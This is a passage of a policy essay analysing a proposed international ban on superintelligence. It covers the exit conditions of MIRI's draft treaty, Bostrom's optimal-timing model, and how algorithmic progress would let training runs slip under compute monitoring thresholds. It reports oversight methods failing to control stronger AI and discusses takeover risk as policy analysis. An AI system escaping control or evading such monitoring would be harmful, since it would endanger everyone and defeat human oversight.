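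The mathematical arguments for impossibility rule out certainty that a superintelligent system is safe, but they don't rule out a low risk. Thezvi doubts that anyone could ever prove such a system safe, yet asks only that the risk be very low, "not zero". Repeated failures of actual control methods would be better evidence of impossibility. Tegmark told Ball that he and three MIT students had studied recursive scalable oversight, in which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones in a chain. He said that control failed 92% of the time in their most optimistic scenario. That is a strong reason not to rely on this method today, but it is little evidence about methods that researchers might invent in the next thirty years.

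A ban could also make its own condition impossible to meet by prohibiting the experiments needed to meet it. Bostrom gives Ball some support on this point. He expects a "safety windfall" once researchers have a system capable of AGI, because they could then study it directly and use it to speed up their work. If he is right, a ban that never allowed such a system might prevent researchers from gathering the most useful evidence. The exceptions for supervised projects in MIRI's draft would reduce this problem.

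Whether anyone could certify safety depends on what they would have to certify and who has the authority to do it. California's nuclear ban has a certifier that cannot act without a federal finding, and the 2015 conditions for gene editing had no certifier. Ball said that aviation regulators require positive statements about a plane's parts, such as the chemistry of a turbine blade, rather than proof that the plane will never crash. He couldn't see what the equivalent statements would be for an AI system that can do almost anything. Tegmark answered that regulators still want an overall figure, such as the average number of flight hours before a failure, and let companies work out how to achieve it.

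Ball's thought experiment suggests that a narrow question could be easier to settle. He imagined a law requiring the Supreme Court to vote publicly on whether each new model was likely to take over the world. He wouldn't support the law, but he wouldn't worry about the results, because he thought the justices would vote 9–0 that a beneficial future model was not a threat. They could be unanimous and still be wrong, so the example shows only that a certifier with a clear question can reach a verdict.

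A fixed test might also become outdated. Ball pointed out that American drug trials measure average results across large populations, so they are poorly suited to treatments tailored to one patient. A test written for today's AI systems could be just as poorly suited to a later design, even if that design were much safer.

The third claim, that politics would keep the ban in place, has the strongest historical support. Governments kept the whaling moratorium even after their scientists had finished a method for setting safe catches. Ball predicted a similar outcome if union representatives and other stakeholders sat on the panel, since they might reject a harmless model because it would replace workers. Tegmark agreed that people signed the statement for many different reasons. Retired admiral Mike Mullen feared loss of control, Bannon and Sanders worried that workers would become dependent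 on handouts, and some religious leaders thought superintelligence would harm human dignity. Evidence that superintelligence could be controlled might satisfy Mullen, but it wouldn't address the others' concerns.

Bostrom describes how a delay could continue indefinitely without anyone deciding to make it permanent. A swimmer who has resolved to enter cold water may keep deciding to wait another minute, and officials could postpone a launch in the same way each time the date arrived. Even perfectly consistent officials might do this, because each new group would have its own reasons for delay if its members were healthy enough to wait a few decades. He thinks competition would usually prevent this, but not if one international body controlled the timing. He also expects a moratorium to be harder to end if it came from a mass movement that stigmatised superintelligence than if officials adopted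 it for practical reasons.

Research could answer the first of these claims, and a named certifier with a precise question could answer the second. Neither would help if a few governments could block every vote to lift the ban.

### A worked example of the wait

Suppose, for illustration, that in any given year there is a 20% chance that scientists agree superintelligence will be safe and a 30% chance that the public accepts it. If the two are independent of each other and of previous years, the chance that both conditions hold in a given year is 0.20 × 0.30 = 6%, and the expected wait is 1/0.06, or about 17 years.

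The wait could be much shorter or longer than the average. The ban has about an even chance of ending within 11 years and a 16% chance of lasting longer than 30. If there is also a 10% chance that the conditions are impossible to meet, the average wait becomes infinite, but the ban still has an even chance of ending within about 13 years. A critic who said the average wait was infinite and a supporter who said the ban would probably end within 14 years would both be right.

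Scientific and public opinion are unlikely to be independent. If voters trusted scientists, public support would tend to rise when a scientific consensus formed. If the public approved in every year that scientists agreed, both conditions would hold 20% of the time, which is the maximum, and the expected wait would be five years. But the two could also move in opposite directions. Scientists might become confident only after working with systems so capable that they had begun to take people's jobs, and public support might then collapse. If both conditions held only 2% of the time, the expected wait would be 50 years.

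Suppose the ban also has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, for example because a major power withdraws. In the table, the ban counts as ending properly if both conditions hold in the year it collapses.

| How the conditions are related | Chance that both hold in a year | Expected wait if the ban cannot collapse | Chance that the ban collapses first |
|---|---|---|---|
| They coincide as often as possible | 20% | 5 years | 17% |
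| They are independent | 6% | 17 years | 44% |
| They rarely coincide | 2% | 50 years | 71% |
| They never coincide | 0% | Forever | 100% |

With independent conditions, the ban would last a little over nine years on average, because it would end when the conditions were met or when the ban failed, whichever came first. That is much shorter than 17 years, but supporters would still have reason for concern, since 44% of these bans would end before anyone had met the conditions. If the conditions never coincided, the ban would last 20 years on average and then fail.

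Treating each year as independent probably overstates the wait, because a scientific consensus that forms one year usually lasts into the next. If each condition stayed met once it was met, the expected wait would fall from 17 years to about six. Drafters could get part of this reduction by letting a scientific finding stand for several years while the public considered it, unless new evidence led the certifier to withdraw it.

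### Why a ban may weaken before it ends

Modeling the ban's failure as a yearly chance of collapse assumes that the ban is fully effective until it fails. A ban that limits computing power could instead lose its effect gradually, even if every government obeyed it. The thresholds in MIRI's draft, 10^24 operations for prohibited training and 10^22 for monitored training, measure how much computation developers use, not what the resulting system can do.

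Suppose algorithms improve threefold a year, so that each year developers need a third as much computation as the year before to reach the same level of ability. The two thresholds are a hundredfold apart, and 3^4.2 is about 100. After 4.2 years, a developer could therefore use 10^22 operations, without approval or monitoring, to match what required 10^24 when the treaty began.

The treaty's limit on chips wouldn't prevent this by itself. According to MIRI, anyone could keep up to 16 chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100 outside monitored facilities, roughly as many as a well-funded university laboratory has. If each chip had a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and ran at 40% of that, 16 chips would need about five years to complete 10^24 operations, but only 18 days for 10^22. Threefold annual improvement would cut the five-year job to 18 days within 4.2 years.

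This kind of progress is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as training. The restrictions would cover more efficient training methods, training spread across many sites, and better AI chips. If the restrictions slowed improvement to 50% a year, the gap between the thresholds would last about 11 years. For the gap to last 30 years, improvement would have to stay below about 17% a year.

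The treaty's technical body could also lower the thresholds, but lower thresholds would be harder to enforce. If training efficiency tripled every year for ten years, a training run of about 1.7 × 10^19 operations would match one at the original 10^24 limit. A single H100 could do this in 12 hours. MIRI estimates that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so a home computer might need between a day and a half and five days. Inspectors who can monitor a few hundred data centres could not monitor hundreds of millions of homes.

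On this calculation, the treaty could lose its safety margin before its exit conditions were met. That doesn't mean people would be training superintelligence at home, since developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 operations by 2025 and none was superintelligent. Algorithms might also improve more slowly without large experiments to test them.

An incomplete ban would weaken as developers outside it caught up. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint American and Chinese pause that other countries ignored would probably gain a couple of years. A worldwide ban would last longer, but Bostrom considers it especially likely to become permanent, because AI development could not continue anywhere. Governments would thus have to choose between an incomplete ban that others could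 evade and a worldwide ban that would be hard to end.

A late collapse could also be more dangerous than an early one. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the ban, developers could use years of progress as soon as it ended. Bostrom warns that AI might then advance explosively, before society had any experience with intermediate systems. MIRI's draft tries to limit this danger by requiring a country to give 12 months' notice of withdrawal and cooperate with measures to remove its capacity to build superintelligence. A government that was leaving in order to build superintelligence would have little reason to cooperate.

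### The cost of waiting

Opponents of delay also argue that a ban would lead to deaths even if it worked perfectly. Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligent system could develop cures for disease and ageing. At that rate, about a billion people would die during a 17-year wait, though nobody knows how many of those deaths superintelligence would have prevented.

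In his first model, the choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He assumes people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a successful launch would reduce everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which corresponds to a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40. On these assumptions, the launch would be worthwhile at any risk below about 97%.

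Bostrom then allows people to wait while safety research reduces the risk. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the yearly gain in safety is greater than the yearly loss from people dying before the launch. The best launch time is:

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the initial risk, r is the rate at which research reduces it, m₀ is the death rate before the launch (1/40 a year) and m₁ is the rate after a successful one (1/1,400). If the formula gives zero or less, it is best to launch immediately. The online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes these results:

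| Yearly reduction in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2 years |

The 17-year wait in the worked example is longer than any of these. Tegmark told Ball that the chance of losing control was over 90% without regulation, while Ball put the risk of an AI takeover that killed large numbers of people at around 0.01%. If safety research cut the risk by 10% a year, Bostrom's formula would give a wait of about 15 years for an initial risk of 90%, and no wait for Ball's figure. Neither man was estimating exactly the risk that the formula uses, but their estimates help explain why they disagree so strongly about delay.

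The formula also implies a very high tolerance for risk. If research reduces the risk by 10% a year, the best time to launch under the formula is when the chance of killing everyone has fallen to about 19%. If research reduces it by 50% a year, the threshold is about 3%. A certifier that required a risk below 1 in 10,000 would have to wait much longer, about 81 years at the slower rate and 12 years at the faster one if the risk started at 50%. The same ban could therefore look temporary or nearly permanent, depending on how fast safety research went.

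In a more detailed model, Bostrom separates the time before researchers have a system capable of AGI from the time between building it and fully deploying it. He expects safety to improve fastest just after the system exists. He therefore often finds it best to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", moving quickly to that point and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment.

MIRI's treaty would stop AI development much earlier, before anyone built an AGI that could automate AI research. Under Bostrom's assumptions, governments would then wait for decades at a stage when each year improved safety only moderately. Scher and colleagues fear that once AI systems could do AI research, they might produce a substantially superhuman system within months or a few years. Bostrom's short pause depends on people being able to stop at that point, and if they couldn't, stopping earlier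 would be the only safe option.

How much a pause helps also depends on what researchers do with it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a pause that removes the danger of moving to more capable systems but leaves people exposed to existing ones. If existing systems pose a danger of w a month, and research reduces it at a rate m, a pause of δ months adds an exposure of w(1 − e^(−mδ))/m. If research achieves nothing, the pause adds δ × w and brings no benefit afterwards. Ball's question about whether research could continue is therefore central to whether a ban does any good.

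The fraction (1 − e^(−mδ))/m measures the pause in what the paper calls effective months. If research reduced the danger by about 2% a month, a one-year pause would count as about 10.7 effective months, but a ten-year pause would count as only about 45. In this model, later months matter less than earlier ones.

### Replies to the case for speed

Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, calls the accelerationist position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Häggström, a 58-year-old Swedish mathematician, fears that an AI catastrophe could kill him before he reaches 65. Bostrom argues that older people should generally favour an earlier launch because they have less time to wait. Häggström's reaction shows how much an older person's preference depends on their view of the risk, and Bostrom acknowledges that people's preferences may differ because their beliefs do.

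The model also leaves out future generations. If everyone died, the loss would include all the people who might have lived later. Bostrom himself concluded in 2003 that even very long delays could in theory be worthwhile for their sake if delay made extinction less likely. He acknowledges in his online post that other factors matter in deciding which timeline would be best "all things considered". A government that valued future generations could accept all his calculations and still keep the ban for much longer.

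The results also depend heavily on the assumed 1,400-year lifespan. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the highest acceptable risk in the first model would fall from 97% to 33%. People might also refuse a gamble that improved their average prospects. Bostrom notes that few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once. When he adds a moderate aversion to risk, some of the best waiting times get longer, but the general pattern remains.

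Tegmark replies that people can have many of the medical benefits without superintelligence. He cites AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins and helps researchers discover drugs, and he expects controllable tools to help cure cancer. If he is right, a ban that allowed such tools would cause far fewer deaths than the daily death toll suggests.

Bostrom's model supports this reply if the tools work well enough. He considers a case where people become confident that age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years without AGI. Waiting 50 years for a much safer launch might then make sense, because it would carry less risk of death than a ten-year wait does now. Drafters who expected a long ban would therefore have a strong reason to protect medical AI explicitly, as MIRI's draft does for medical diagnosis.

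### If the conditions are never met

Some supporters would accept the ban even if it never ended. Tegmark wants to ensure that "no one is allowed to build it before it can be controlled". If nobody ever learned to control superintelligence, that principle would prohibit it forever. He doesn't regard this as a bleak future, because people would stay in charge and could keep improving their AI tools.

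Even Bostrom's calculations sometimes favour a permanent ban. When the initial risk is 99% and research makes no progress, he finds that never launching is best. If people also discount future years of life by 3% a year, never launching is best at a risk of 50% too, provided life after a launch would be longer but no better. These assumptions are strong, but the results show that someone who cares only about people alive today could reasonably choose never to build superintelligence.

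A permanent ban is much harder to defend if the conditions remain unmet for reasons other than danger. Suppose researchers developed a reliable method of control, but governments never appointed anyone to certify it, or one government used its veto to hold back a rival. Patients would lose possible cures, and the world would gain little safety. Bostrom worries that a pause could turn into a "de facto permaban" in this way. Outsiders might not be able to tell whether a fifty-year-old ban reflected a real danger or a failure of institutions. It would be easier to tell if a certifier regularly published which conditions remained unmet and why.

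Supporters who would accept an indefinite ban also have to consider whether it would last. If a ban had a 5% chance of collapsing each year and its conditions were never met, it would have only about an 8% chance of lasting 50 years. So these supporters would still have good reason to fund research into controlling superintelligence, because somebody might build it after the ban failed.
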